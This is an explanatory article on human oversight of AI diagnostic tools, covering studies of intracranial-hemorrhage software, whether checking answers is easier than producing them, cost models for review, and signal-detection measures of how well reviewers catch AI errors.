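# Checking an AI's Output for Errors Versus Doing the Task: Human Oversight and Diagnostic Software

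## What is the difference between noticing an AI's errors and doing its task?

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person watches what the system produces and steps in when something goes wrong. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs (BMJ Future Health, 2026). But "review" can mean two different jobs. In an independent reading, the clinician works through the whole case from the original data and then compares the result with the AI's. In error detection, the clinician only has to notice that an AI output is wrong, and doesn't need to be able to produce the right one.

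The reviewer's specific duties determine whether detecting an AI's errors is less work than doing its task, and whether it keeps patients as safe.

### One scan, several possible jobs

A head CT scan is a stack of X-ray cross-sections in which fresh blood looks brighter than the surrounding brain. Bleeding inside the skull is an emergency, and several companies sell software that looks for it. The software labels a scan as showing bleeding or clear, and often highlights the suspicious spot. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to illustrate a general framework for overseeing AI.

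A hospital with such a tool could have its radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans, read every scan independently and use the software as a second opinion. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Mabit, Lepoittevin and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar arrangement on night shifts at the University Hospital of Poitiers. Junior doctors wrote preliminary reports without seeing the AI result, and a senior radiologist took it into account the next morning.

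The radiologists could instead check each verdict by looking at the scan with the software's answer in front of them. In practice, this is close to ordinary reading. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) followed radiologists across 67 Moscow hospitals who had AI results available and could use or ignore them.

Checking only the flagged scans would save much more time, but nobody would be looking for the bleeds that the software missed. Research can have the same problem. *Clinical Impact of an AI Decision Support System* compared the software's positive flags with specialists' final reports and did not re-evaluate the 2,018 scans that the software had cleared, so it could count false flags but not misses.

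In a newer arrangement, the AI writes the report and the radiologist edits and signs it. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, radiologists interpreted 11,980 plain X-rays this way, and each draft typically took three seconds to generate. A draft can be wrong because it leaves something out. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, points out that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

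Finally, the radiologist could track the tool's error rate over months instead of looking at individual patients' results as they come in. In Moscow, experts examined 80 randomly chosen scans per tool every month.

### Doing, detecting, correcting, and seeing a malfunction

Four separate acts hide in these jobs, and being able to perform one is no guarantee of the next.

Doing the task means searching the whole scan to decide whether there is blood anywhere in it. Detecting an error can take much less work. If the software flags a bright spot that is really a harmless calcium deposit, a reviewer who recognises calcium can reject the flag without searching anywhere else. In Poitiers, calcium accounted for 16 of the software's 46 false alarms. Rejecting the flag does not clear the patient, because there could still be a bleed on another slice.

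If an AI gives a yes-or-no answer, detecting an error more or less corrects it, since if "bleeding" is wrong then "no bleeding" is right. With more detailed outputs, a reviewer can notice an error without knowing the right answer. For example, some tools outline the blood and calculate its volume. A reviewer might see at a glance that the outline includes bone but not know the true volume.

Correcting an error also takes authority. A technician who spots a bleed the AI missed but cannot change the report can get the error corrected only by reaching someone who can. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, report a proposal that an effective overseer needs enough power over the system, enough access to the relevant facts, and appropriate intentions. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish monitoring from intervening. An override, in which the reviewer rejects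 or replaces the AI's output, is a form of intervening.

A malfunction, by contrast, is a lasting drop in the system's reliability. The Poitiers software missed 11 of 98 bleeds while working normally. A malfunction would be a lasting increase in that miss rate, which nobody could detect from a single scan.

Doctors can be competent at a task and still fail to notice an AI getting worse at it. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 48 participants, over a third of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers fixed the AI's verdicts in advance so that it was right 90% of the time in the first ten trials, then 60%, then 50%, then never. Half the participants gave an unaided answer before seeing each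 verdict, and the accuracy of those answers did not decline. Yet only 6 of the 48 reported afterwards that they had noticed the AI getting worse, rising to 18 when they were asked directly whether anything had changed. Forty laboratory trials gave them little time to form an impression of the AI, but its accuracy also fell far more steeply than it would in most real cases.

It also seems possible to notice an AI's errors without being able to do its task. Someone who cannot read a CT scan could see on a chart that the software flagged twice as many patients this week as last, and call the vendor. Gaube and colleagues list changes in alert rates among the signals for this longer-term layer of oversight.

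Watching rates also has limits. A monthly batch of 80 scans in Moscow would have contained, on average, about one bleed that the software missed, so two misses in a month could easily be chance. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a joint statement by five professional societies, notes that hospitals cannot calculate a tool's true accuracy in real time and suggests using the radiologist's final report as a stand-in. This works less well the more radiologists defer to the tool, because when a radiologist goes along with a miss, the report agrees with the software and the hospital records the miss as a success.

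Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) write in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* that radiology AI commonly goes unmonitored after deployment, so users must work out for themselves which outputs are reliable.

### How often is there an error to notice?

Diagnostic software can fail to report disease that is present (a missed finding) or report disease that is absent (a false finding). Sensitivity and specificity describe how often it makes these errors. Sensitivity is the percentage of patients with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity is the percentage of patients without it whom the software clears.

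*Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model* (Kiefer, Kopp and colleagues, 2023) covers 432 head CT scans from the trauma department in Erlangen, Germany, of which 52 showed bleeding. The software flagged 51 of the 52, a sensitivity of 98%, and cleared 341 of the 380 scans without bleeding, a specificity of 90%. Yet 39 of its 90 flags were false, because prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease, was low. Scans without bleeding outnumbered scans with it by about seven to one, so an error rate of about 10% among them was enough to produce 39 false flags alongside the 51 correct ones.

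The Poitiers study shows the same software at two levels of prevalence, because Mabit and colleagues reported minor and major head injuries separately.

| | Minor injury | Major injury |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 570 | 112 |
| Scans with bleeding (prevalence) | 55 (10%) | 43 (38%) |
| Bleeds flagged (sensitivity) | 47 of 55 (85%) | 40 of 43 (93%) |
| Bleed-free scans cleared (specificity) | 478 of 515 (93%) | 60 of 69 (87%) |
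| Flags that were false | 37 of 84 (44%) | 9 of 49 (18%) |
| Clear verdicts that were wrong | 8 of 486 (1.6%) | 3 of 63 (4.8%) |

The last two rows give the error rates a reviewer would face. Among minor injuries, a flag was false almost half the time, which should keep a reviewer alert. A verdict of "clear" was wrong only about once in 61 scans, so someone checking those verdicts would find nothing wrong in scan after scan, yet those are the scans that contain the missed bleeds. Results from one setting may not carry over to another. Sensitivity and specificity can also vary with the kind of patient. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a study of emergency brain scans, found that the software had higher sensitivity in patients who came in with neurological problems and higher specificity in those who came in with injuries.

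Long runs of correct answers encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. Schlicker and colleagues quote the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who described people using automation as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information-seeking and processing". According to Langer, Lazar and Baum, the EU's AI Act uses the term slightly differently, to mean overtrust in AI outputs, which is an attitude rather than skipped work. A radiologist who sees "no findings" and scrolls through the slices faster than usual shows automation bias in Mosier and Skitka's sense. A radiologist who searches every slice carefully and still cannot see a faint bleed also agrees with a wrong verdict, but not from a lack of vigilance, so urging that doctor to be more vigilant will not help much.

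### In what sense is error detection the weaker role?

Gaube and colleagues describe three goals for oversight, which they call increasingly demanding. In a handover, the human takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the human identifies inadequate output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the human must correct the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone well enough that human and AI together outperform either one alone.

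This ordering is based on what oversight achieves, not on the skill it requires. Handover comes lowest, but when the software in Erlangen produced no result for three scans, whoever took them over had to be able to read a head CT.

Combining separate answers from doctors and software can easily overestimate how well the two would perform together. During the Poitiers night shifts, junior doctors found 18 of 21 bleeds with one false alarm, and the software found 19 with six. Mabit and colleagues put the two together at 20 bleeds with one false alarm, better than either alone. But no junior doctor worked with the software on those shifts, and the researchers combined two separate sets of answers. The combined figures match those of a doctor who accepts both of the extra bleeds the software found and rejects its false alarms, which would require near-perfect error detection.

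The Moscow radiologists had the software's results available. They missed 12 of 1,101 bleeds and raised 4 false alarms, while the software alone missed 45 bleeds and raised 293 false alarms. However, the software had identified all 12 of the bleeds that the radiologists missed. The study did not include radiologists working without AI, so it cannot show whether radiologists using the software do better than both radiologists alone and the software alone. It also cannot show how much of the radiologists' performance came from catching the software's mistakes and how much came from reading the scans well.

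People who treat error detection as a lesser role than doing the task might mean that it takes less effort, takes less skill, or has to meet a lower standard. Each of these is an empirical claim that could be false.

Someone checking an AI's output can skip part of the search, which ought to save time when the AI is right, but that saving can disappear when the AI is wrong. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* describes a study of software that detects brain bleeds, in which the median reading took 1 minute 14 seconds longer when the software raised a false alarm and 1 minute 5 seconds longer when it missed a bleed. The total effort depends on how often the tool errs and how long the checker takes to resolve each doubt.

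The claim about skill matters for staffing. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says that overseers are typically either experts in the subject or people trained to detect AI failures. If training in detecting failures were enough, a hospital would not need a radiologist for every check. But the errors that good software still makes may be mostly ones that are hard to spot. The one bleed that the Erlangen software missed measured 4 by 2 millimetres, and *Development and evaluation of a deep learning-assisted diagnostic support system* notes that detecting small bleeds takes considerable expertise. The same paper reports that several countries let radiographers, the staff who operate the scanners, give a preliminary evaluation of urgent images, so there are options between a full specialist and a novice.

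The standard of success may be the hardest of the three to define. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that effective oversight depends on detecting errors reliably. They borrow signal detection theory, which measures how well people tell errors from correct outputs separately from how readily they object. Schlicker and colleagues offer two possible tests of whether detection is good enough. Human and AI together should do better than the AI alone, or they should do no worse than humans without AI. When the AI was at most 60% reliable, their participants passed the first test but failed the second, because those who saw its verdicts were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than participants' unaided answers. Although the doctors caught some of the AI's errors, real patients would have been better off if the doctors had not seen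 its verdicts.

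## Is checking an answer easier than producing it?

Solving a hard Sudoku can take an hour of trial and error. Anyone who can read digits can check a finished one in a couple of minutes by confirming that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit once. The belief that overseeing an AI takes less effort than doing its task assumes that the task is also easier to check than to do, which is true of some tasks but not others.

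Someone checking a completed Sudoku doesn't have to search for the solution. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a paper on training language models, points out that any way of checking answers can also be used to produce them, by testing candidates until one passes. Producing an answer is harder only because there may be an enormous number of candidates to test. The P versus NP question in computer science is whether some cleverer method can always avoid that search.

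Many mathematical answers are easier to check than to find. A matrix is a grid of numbers that turns one list of numbers, a vector, into another. An eigenvector of a matrix *A* is a vector that *A* only stretches by some factor λ, so that *Av* = λ*v*. Finding one means solving equations, but testing a claimed one takes a single multiplication. Suppose the matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and someone says that (1, 1) is an eigenvector with λ = 3. Multiplying gives (2 + 1, 1 + 2) = (3, 3), which is 3 times (1, 1), so the claim is right.

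*Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026), an essay on university mathematics teaching, uses the term "bounded checks" for tests like this, which confirm or refute an answer without recomputing it. A student who could not have found the eigenvector can still confirm it. Osano also includes checking that a probability lies between 0 and 1, which is a much weaker test. A probability of 1.4 must be wrong, but 0.4 passes whether it is right or not. Many quick checks are one-sided in this way, so passing them is fairly weak evidence that an answer is right.

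### Where the advantage disappears

Checking the product of two large matrices can take far less arithmetic than computing it. To test whether *AB* = *C*, you can pick a random vector *x* and compare *A*(*Bx*) with *Cx*. Repeating this with new random vectors makes it very unlikely that a wrong product will pass. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) therefore slightly overstate the case in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* when they write that verifying a matrix product offers no shortcut of the kind Sudoku has. But a checker who doesn't know this method would have to multiply the matrices again, so whether checking an answer is easier than producing it can depend on who is checking.

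Other questions have no known shortcut for checking the answer. Osano's example is deciding whether an exponential or a logistic curve better describes how something grows. The answer can't be checked by substituting it into an equation, and judging it takes "essentially the competence needed to have done the work". Osano thinks it can take more competence than that, because a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid.

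Checking an answer can even be harder than producing one. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, compare producing an answer to throwing a dart at a board. A bigger board is easier to hit, but its exact edge can still be hard to trace. For example, you can easily draw two networks that differ in structure by giving one three links and the other four, but it is much harder to judge whether two large networks that someone else drew are the same with the points moved around. Having many right answers doesn't always make checking hard, though. There are infinitely many odd numbers, and dividing by two shows whether a number is odd.

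If a question has exactly one right answer, anyone who can produce that answer can also check a proposed one by working out their own and comparing the two. This check is an independent reading, and it saves no work compared with doing the task.

### Language models as checkers

Language models are convenient for measuring the gap because the same model can both solve problems and judge solutions. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected step-by-step solutions by three leading models to 80 recent olympiad-level problems, and human experts marked 1,860 steps as right or wrong. Each model then judged its own solutions. On all but a few problems, the share of steps on which the model's verdict matched the experts' was higher than the share of steps the model had got right.

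This is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that approved every step without checking would match the experts exactly as often as the steps were right, making its verification rate equal to its solve rate. Weaker models came close to approving every step. The published scores for one of them, Llama-3.3-70B, imply that it accepted about 98% of correct steps and caught only about 10% of wrong ones.

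Whether checking is easier also depends on the type of task. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, which fell into two clusters. In the first, the models judged answers well relative to how well they solved the problems. This cluster contained mathematics problems, Sudoku and 3SAT, a logic puzzle where the solver must make a long list of conditions true at once. Checking helped less in the second cluster, which contained matrix multiplication and questions about science, social science and common sense. The researchers explain the result for the knowledge questions by arguing that verifying an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it.

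The gain from checking is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. If a solver is right 60% of the time and accepted answers are right 75% of the time, the gain is 15 points. Gains were larger in the cluster that included Sudoku. They were smallest when a model checked its own work, and they shrank as the checker's solutions became more similar to the solver's.

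An answer to a knowledge question can be easier to check than to produce, because recognising a fact can be easier than recalling it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained models on invented facts, such as imaginary cures for imaginary diseases, and found that the models could confirm a fact before they could supply it. With enough training, the gap usually closed. When the researchers then changed a fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as well. A checker who relies on recognition may therefore accept wrong answers too readily, especially plausible ones. They note, for example, that "London" is harder to reject as the capital of France than "Banana".

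Two results from 2025 are less favourable to checking. Chandak and colleagues found that models were about as accurate at producing answers as at verifying them on two popular benchmarks. However, their scoring was strict. A model had to judge every multiple-choice option separately, and got credit only if it accepted the right one and rejected all the others. In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues gave models 324 faulty computer programs and asked for an input on which each would fail. The best model managed this for fewer than 9% of them, although its rating suggested that it could have solved about 48% of the problems from scratch. Producing a failing input requires more than noticing that a program is wrong, and the researchers deliberately chose subtle mistakes. Half of the programs had passed at least 17 tests before failing one. But the errors that remain in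 good diagnostic software may also be subtle, because the developers have already fixed the easy ones.

All of these results concern language models, not people, and newer models have overtaken most of the ones involved. A hospital can't use these results to predict how fast or how carefully a radiologist would check. But it can still ask whether each output gives the checker something to test or leaves the checker to search for errors.

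### Which diagnostic outputs have a bounded check?

Checking a marked spot on an image is the closest thing in radiology to checking a completed Sudoku, because the reviewer only has to look at that spot and the neighbouring slices. But the check still requires training, since the reviewer must be able to tell fresh blood from a calcium deposit.

Anyone who reads a report can spot a left/right contradiction without opening the scan. If the findings describe a bleed on the left and the summary puts it on the right, one of them is wrong. This check misses reports that name the wrong side consistently, and working out which of two contradictory lines is correct requires looking at the image.

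A reviewer can check a measurement by repeating it, which duplicates the software's work only for one object that the software has already found. The reviewer can also compare the software's figure with a rough estimate. The volume of a bleed is commonly estimated as half the product of its length, width and height, so a bleed of 4 by 3 by 2 centimetres holds about 12 millilitres. A software result of 120 millilitres would indicate an error, but the estimate is too crude to show whether a result of 14 is wrong.

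When software labels a scan only "normal" or "abnormal", the reviewer doesn't know where to look. They can confirm "abnormal" by finding one abnormality, but can reject it only after searching the whole scan. Confirming "normal" also takes a full search, though a single abnormality is enough to refute it. Software can make "abnormal" easy to check by marking the location, but it can't do the same for "normal", because the reviewer has to check the whole scan to know that nothing is there.

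Omitted findings are the hardest errors to check for, because usually the only way to find what a diagnostic report has left out is to search the whole image. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes a similar problem in language models, which may judge a solution well when they see it but silently omit acceptable solutions when they have to list them. Checking for omissions is easier when something outside the report indicates what it should contain. If last year's report describes a lung nodule and this year's doesn't mention one, comparing the two is enough to raise the question, though it would never reveal a new nodule.

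These differences matter because the outputs that take the most work to check can be by far the most common. In Poitiers, the software cleared 85% of the scans for minor head injuries. A reviewer could check the flagged scans by looking at the marked spots, but would have had to search every cleared scan to catch the few bleeds among them. That search is most of the work the software might have saved. How often clinicians catch missed and false findings is a separate empirical question.

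### When is a full check worth the time?

If there is no bounded check, someone has to decide whether a full one is worth the time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) works through this decision for office work, using a short brief of financial figures about three companies. Checking everything in the brief takes nine lookups in the companies' filings at 3 minutes each, or 27 minutes. An error that escapes takes 10 hours, or 600 minutes, to put right. If a share *q* of drafts contain an error, sending them out unchecked adds an average of 600*q* minutes of later work per draft. A full check therefore saves time on average when 600*q* is more than 27, which means an error rate above 27/600 = 4.5%. The 27-minute check would avoid an expected loss of 12 minutes at an error rate of 2%, and 60 minutes at 10%.

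This calculation assumes that the reviewer checks everything or nothing, and that a full check finds every error. Lijo also has a more general model, in which checking brings diminishing returns. If an error is present, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. The reviewer should stop when another minute of checking would, on average, save less than a minute later. Suppose κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes, and an error that escapes review loses 600 minutes. Then the reviewer should stop once the chance that the draft still contains an undetected error falls to 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

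If the AI makes errors in 10% of drafts, the reviewer should check for about 12 minutes, and if it makes them in 2%, for about 4 minutes. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts still go out wrong. A better AI therefore saves the reviewer time but doesn't make the final product more reliable until its error rate drops below 0.85%, when checking stops being worthwhile.

This only works if the reviewer knows the error rate. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose instructions contained the prices above. The reviewer checked nothing in three out of four reviews when the stated error rate was 2%, and always checked everything when it was 10% or higher. In another condition, the instructions gave the error rate as 3% when it was 30%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure, compared with none when it knew the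 true rate. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error, it corrected the figure. The experiment had no human participants, so it doesn't show that people would respond to a stated error rate in the same way.

The arithmetic is still useful for diagnostic software, as long as the assumed values are realistic. About one in 61 of the "clear" verdicts on minor head injuries in Poitiers was wrong. Suppose a full reading takes five minutes. A radiologist would then spend about five hours reading cleared scans for every bleed the software had missed. If the radiologist noticed only half of those bleeds, each one caught would take about ten hours. Either figure is probably small next to the harm an undetected bleed can do, but the check could be less worthwhile for a less dangerous condition. A hospital that wanted to skip the check would also need good evidence about the error rate. By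 Lijo's calculation, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 4.5% takes about 67 audited cases with no errors.

Lijo also gives figures from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, where experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt. So even if the AI were instant and flawless, work in which an expert reviews every output could go at most 3.7 times as fast as work done by experts alone. This assumes the experts review the work instead of redoing it.

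### Graders who redid the AI's work

People may not stick to reviewing, even when that is the assignment. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, by Cedric Faas and colleagues, describes four workshops, each with three participants who had graded students' work in psychology or computer science. Each participant received 41 printed answers to each of two exercises, along with a sample solution and the points an AI had awarded. The researchers explained that university rules required a person to check whether the AI had graded correctly, and gave participants 20 minutes, which is less than 15 seconds per answer.

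Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their points with the AI's. They didn't enjoy this or have enough time to finish, and the AI seemed to have added a step instead of removing one. "You still had to read everything, you still had to assess everything," one said. Some felt useless or bored. Others were unsure who was responsible for the grades, and one participant, who had concentrated on answers with full marks, felt bad about only taking points away from students. Another knew the job was to oversee the AI but slipped back into old grading habits because the pages looked like an ordinary exam.

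Afterwards, participants thought it would have been better to check only some of the answers, such as those with zero or full points, or those of students who had narrowly failed. In a second session, they designed interfaces that would make this easier. Two of the four groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each answer, because users who see one are more likely to grade every answer. One group separated finding errors from fixing them.

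The workshops had only 12 participants, too few to show how common this behaviour is, and the researchers didn't report how many of the AI's errors the participants caught. Regrading may also have been a more reasonable response than it looks. A score next to a paragraph of free text is much like a bare "abnormal", because participants had only the sample solution to test it against, and students can give a correct answer in many ways. Removing a button might stop people from regrading, but it wouldn't make wrong scores easier to find. Three of the groups suggested having the AI highlight the parts of an answer that had decided the score, which might help. An overseer could then judge those parts first, as a radiologist judges a marked spot, but would still have to read the rest to find a correct point that the AI had overlooked.

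## How is error detection measured?

A good measure of error detection should give a low score both to people who accept everything the AI produces and to people who reject all of it. In the grading workshops, the number of AI errors each participant caught would have meant little on its own, because a participant who rejected every grade would have caught them all. Overall accuracy would also have been inadequate on its own, because a participant who accepted every grade would have been right most of the time if the AI usually was.

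Langer and colleagues take their measures of error detection from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1950s to study how people decide whether they have perceived something faint, such as a quiet tone. Here, the signal is an error in the AI's output. The AI can be wrong or right, and the reviewer can object or accept, so there are four possible results.

| | Reviewer objects | Reviewer accepts |
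|---|---|---|
| AI is wrong | Caught error ("hit") | Overlooked error ("miss") |
| AI is right | False objection ("false alarm") | Correct acceptance ("correct rejection") |

The catch rate, *H*, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer flags as wrong. The false objection rate, *F*, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags. Each rate uses only one row of the table, so a change in how often the AI errs doesn't automatically change either.

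Suppose an AI gets 40 out of 1,000 outputs wrong, and a reviewer has a catch rate of 60% and a false objection rate of 3%. The reviewer catches 24 errors, misses 16, and objects to about 29 correct outputs, and so judges about 955 outputs correctly. Someone who accepted all 1,000 outputs without checking them would judge 960 correctly, which is a higher overall accuracy than the reviewer's.

### Sensitivity and response bias

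The theory assumes that every output gives the reviewer some impression, weak or strong, that something is wrong. Errors give stronger impressions on average, but some correct outputs look odd and some errors look fine. The reviewer objects whenever the impression is stronger than a threshold. In the simplest version, the strengths of the impressions from wrong and correct outputs form two bell curves of equal width.

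Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. Response bias, *c*, is how far the threshold lies from the midpoint between the peaks. Nobody can observe the curves directly, but *H* and *F* are enough to calculate both quantities:

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −(z(*H*) + z(*F*))/2

The function z converts a percentage into the point on a normal distribution (the bell curve) below which that percentage lies, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. For the reviewer above, z(60%) is 0.253 and z(3%) is −1.881, so *d′* is 0.253 + 1.881, or about 2.13, and *c* is −(0.253 − 1.881)/2, or about 0.81.

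A *d′* of 0 would mean that the reviewer objected to correct outputs as often as to wrong ones, which is no better than chance. A positive *c* means that the reviewer leans towards accepting. If *d′* stayed at 2.13, the same reviewer would catch about 80% of errors if they became more suspicious and objected to 10% of correct outputs, but about 42% if they became more reluctant and objected to only 1%. Researchers who report only catch rates can therefore mistake a more suspicious reviewer for one who is better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones.

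*d′* can't be calculated when a reviewer catches every error or never objects falsely, because z(100%) and z(0%) are infinite. A common fix is to count zero misses or zero false objections as half of one. Zero false objections in 50 correct outputs becomes 0.5 in 50, or 1%. But zero in 500 becomes 0.1%, which raises *d′* by about 0.76 just because the study was longer. In small studies with careful reviewers, *d′* can partly reflect the number of trials.

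### What changes them?

Sensitivity depends on how visible the errors are and how well the reviewer can recognise them. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI that scores videos of teaching. The researchers planted wrong scores among its outputs and asked experts how far they agreed with each one. The experts detected 29% of the planted errors when the score was off by two points, 41% when off by three, and 55% when off by four. In two online experiments reported in *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence*, people checked information that an AI had extracted. Their error detection also changed with what the researchers told them beforehand and how the screen presented the information.

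Response bias depends on how often reviewers expect errors and on what they think each kind of mistake would cost. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give a formula for the best threshold. The reviewer should object when the evidence is more than *β* times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one, where

*β* = (share of outputs that are right ÷ share that are wrong) × (stakes when the output is right ÷ stakes when it is wrong).

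The "stakes" are the value of judging the output correctly plus the harm of misjudging it. If 4% of outputs are wrong, the first ratio is 96/4, or 24. If both kinds of mistake were equally bad, the reviewer should therefore object only to evidence at least 24 times as likely to appear when the output is wrong as when it is right. The reviewer in the example objects at a ratio of about 5.7, which is *e*^(*cd′*), where *e* is the base of natural logarithms. This threshold is best if the stakes are about four times as high when the AI is wrong as when it is right. If the AI were wrong only 1% of the time, the stakes would have to be about 17 times as high.

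People seem to shift their thresholds when they think more is at stake. In *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026) asked participants to flag decisions about pay raises that might involve gender discrimination. Participants were much more willing to suspect decisions that denied someone a raise than decisions that granted one (a large effect on response bias), but they were not much better at telling which of them were wrong (a small effect on sensitivity).

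An AI's recommendations can also shift thresholds. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a theme was present. Some worked alone, while others had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The recommendations did not significantly change overall accuracy or *d′*, but they lowered *c* by 0.19 to 0.34, so people needed less evidence to say the theme was there. Those who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge had no effect on *c*.

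This experiment counted finding a theme as a "hit", whereas Langer and colleagues propose counting finding an AI error. Studies of diagnostic software can similarly report how well doctors using the software detect disease. That is useful, but a *d′* for detecting disease does not measure how well the doctors detect the software's mistakes.

It can be reasonable to be swayed by the AI. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) uses signal detection theory to model a person who makes a decision with the help of an alarm. The best strategy uses two thresholds, so that the person requires less evidence after an alarm and more when there is none. A radiologist is right to take a faint bright spot more seriously because reliable software flagged it, but would be wrong to give the flag more weight than its reliability justifies.

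### Why are unfair outputs harder to score?

Langer and colleagues want to apply the same approach to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. However, someone has to know which outputs are wrong to fill in the table of hits and misses. Specialists can usually determine whether a scan shows a bleed, but whether an output is unfair depends on the standard of fairness they choose.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses an example from Langer and colleagues. An AI picks candidates for job interviews, and its provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. The AI invites four of ten men and three of ten women, which breaks the rule because the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. But an overseer could reasonably conclude that the process was fair, especially since inviting one more woman would have made the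 rates equal. Laux and Ruschemeier add that EU non-discrimination law has relied less on statistics than on context and judges' intuition. Accepting the list therefore counts as a missed error under the provider's rule, even though it may be correct under the law.

An individual case may also lack the evidence needed to identify bias. A rejected application may look reasonable until someone compares it with a similar one that succeeded, and Jakob and colleagues point out that such comparisons are often unavailable. In their experiments, they avoided both problems by teaching participants a rule for who deserved a raise, based on three performance scores. They counted any decision that broke the rule as a possible case of bias. This let them calculate *d′*, but the result measures how well people apply the researchers' standard, so a participant who sincerely held a different view of merit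 would appear insensitive to bias.

### How many errors are left after review?

A caught error remains unless someone corrects it, and a false objection adds an error only if it leads to a wrong answer. To work out how many errors remain, we need three more quantities. Let *e* now be the AI's error rate, *k* the share of caught errors that the reviewer corrects, and *g* the share of false objections that lead to a wrong answer.

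Of all outputs, a share *e* are wrong to begin with. The reviewer catches a share *H* of these and corrects a share *k* of the ones caught, which leaves *e*(1 − *Hk*). A share 1 − *e* of outputs are right to begin with. The reviewer objects to a share *F* of these, and a share *g* of those objections turn a right answer into a wrong one, which adds (1 − *e*)*Fg*. The error rate after review is therefore

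*e*(1 − *Hk*) + (1 − *e*)*Fg*.

Suppose the reviewer from the earlier example corrects 90% of the errors they catch, and half of their false objections lead to a wrong answer. If the AI gets 40 of 1,000 outputs wrong, the reviewer corrects about 22 of them and leaves about 18. They also object to about 29 of the 960 correct outputs and make about 14 of those wrong. The total falls from 40 errors to about 33. If the AI gets only 10 of 1,000 wrong, the reviewer corrects about 5 errors but introduces about 15, so the total rises from 10 to about 19. The reviewer is equally skilled in both cases, but the more accurate AI leaves them fewer errors to correct, while the number they introduce rises slightly because more of the outputs are correct to begin with.

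Review breaks even when it corrects as many answers as it spoils, so that *eHk* = (1 − *e*)*Fg*. Rearranging gives *e*/(1 − *e*) = *Fg*/(*Hk*). Here that ratio is 0.015/0.54, so the break-even error rate is about 2.7%. Below that rate, this reviewer adds more errors than they remove. The result also depends on their threshold, as the following table shows for the same sensitivity, *k* and *g*.

| False objection rate | Catch rate | Errors per 1,000 after review, starting from 40 | Starting from 10 | Break-even error rate |
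|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42% | 30 | 11 | 1.3% |
| 3% | 60% | 33 | 19 | 2.7% |
| 10% | 80% | 59 | 52 | 6.5% |

The most suspicious reviewer catches nearly twice as many errors as the most reluctant one but ends up with far more wrong answers. What happens after an objection matters just as much. If a second reader checked every disputed output and only 10% of false objections still led to a wrong answer, the break-even rate for the 3% reviewer would fall from 2.7% to about 0.6%.

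When an output has only two options, such as "bleeding" or "no bleeding", and the reviewer's objection is final, every objection reverses the answer, so *k* and *g* are both 1. The 3% reviewer's break-even rate is then about 4.8%, so even with 40 errors per 1,000, their review would increase the total to about 45. Schlicker and colleagues found some evidence that this can happen. When the AI in the heart-sound experiment was right 90% of the time, participants using it were right only 81% of the time.

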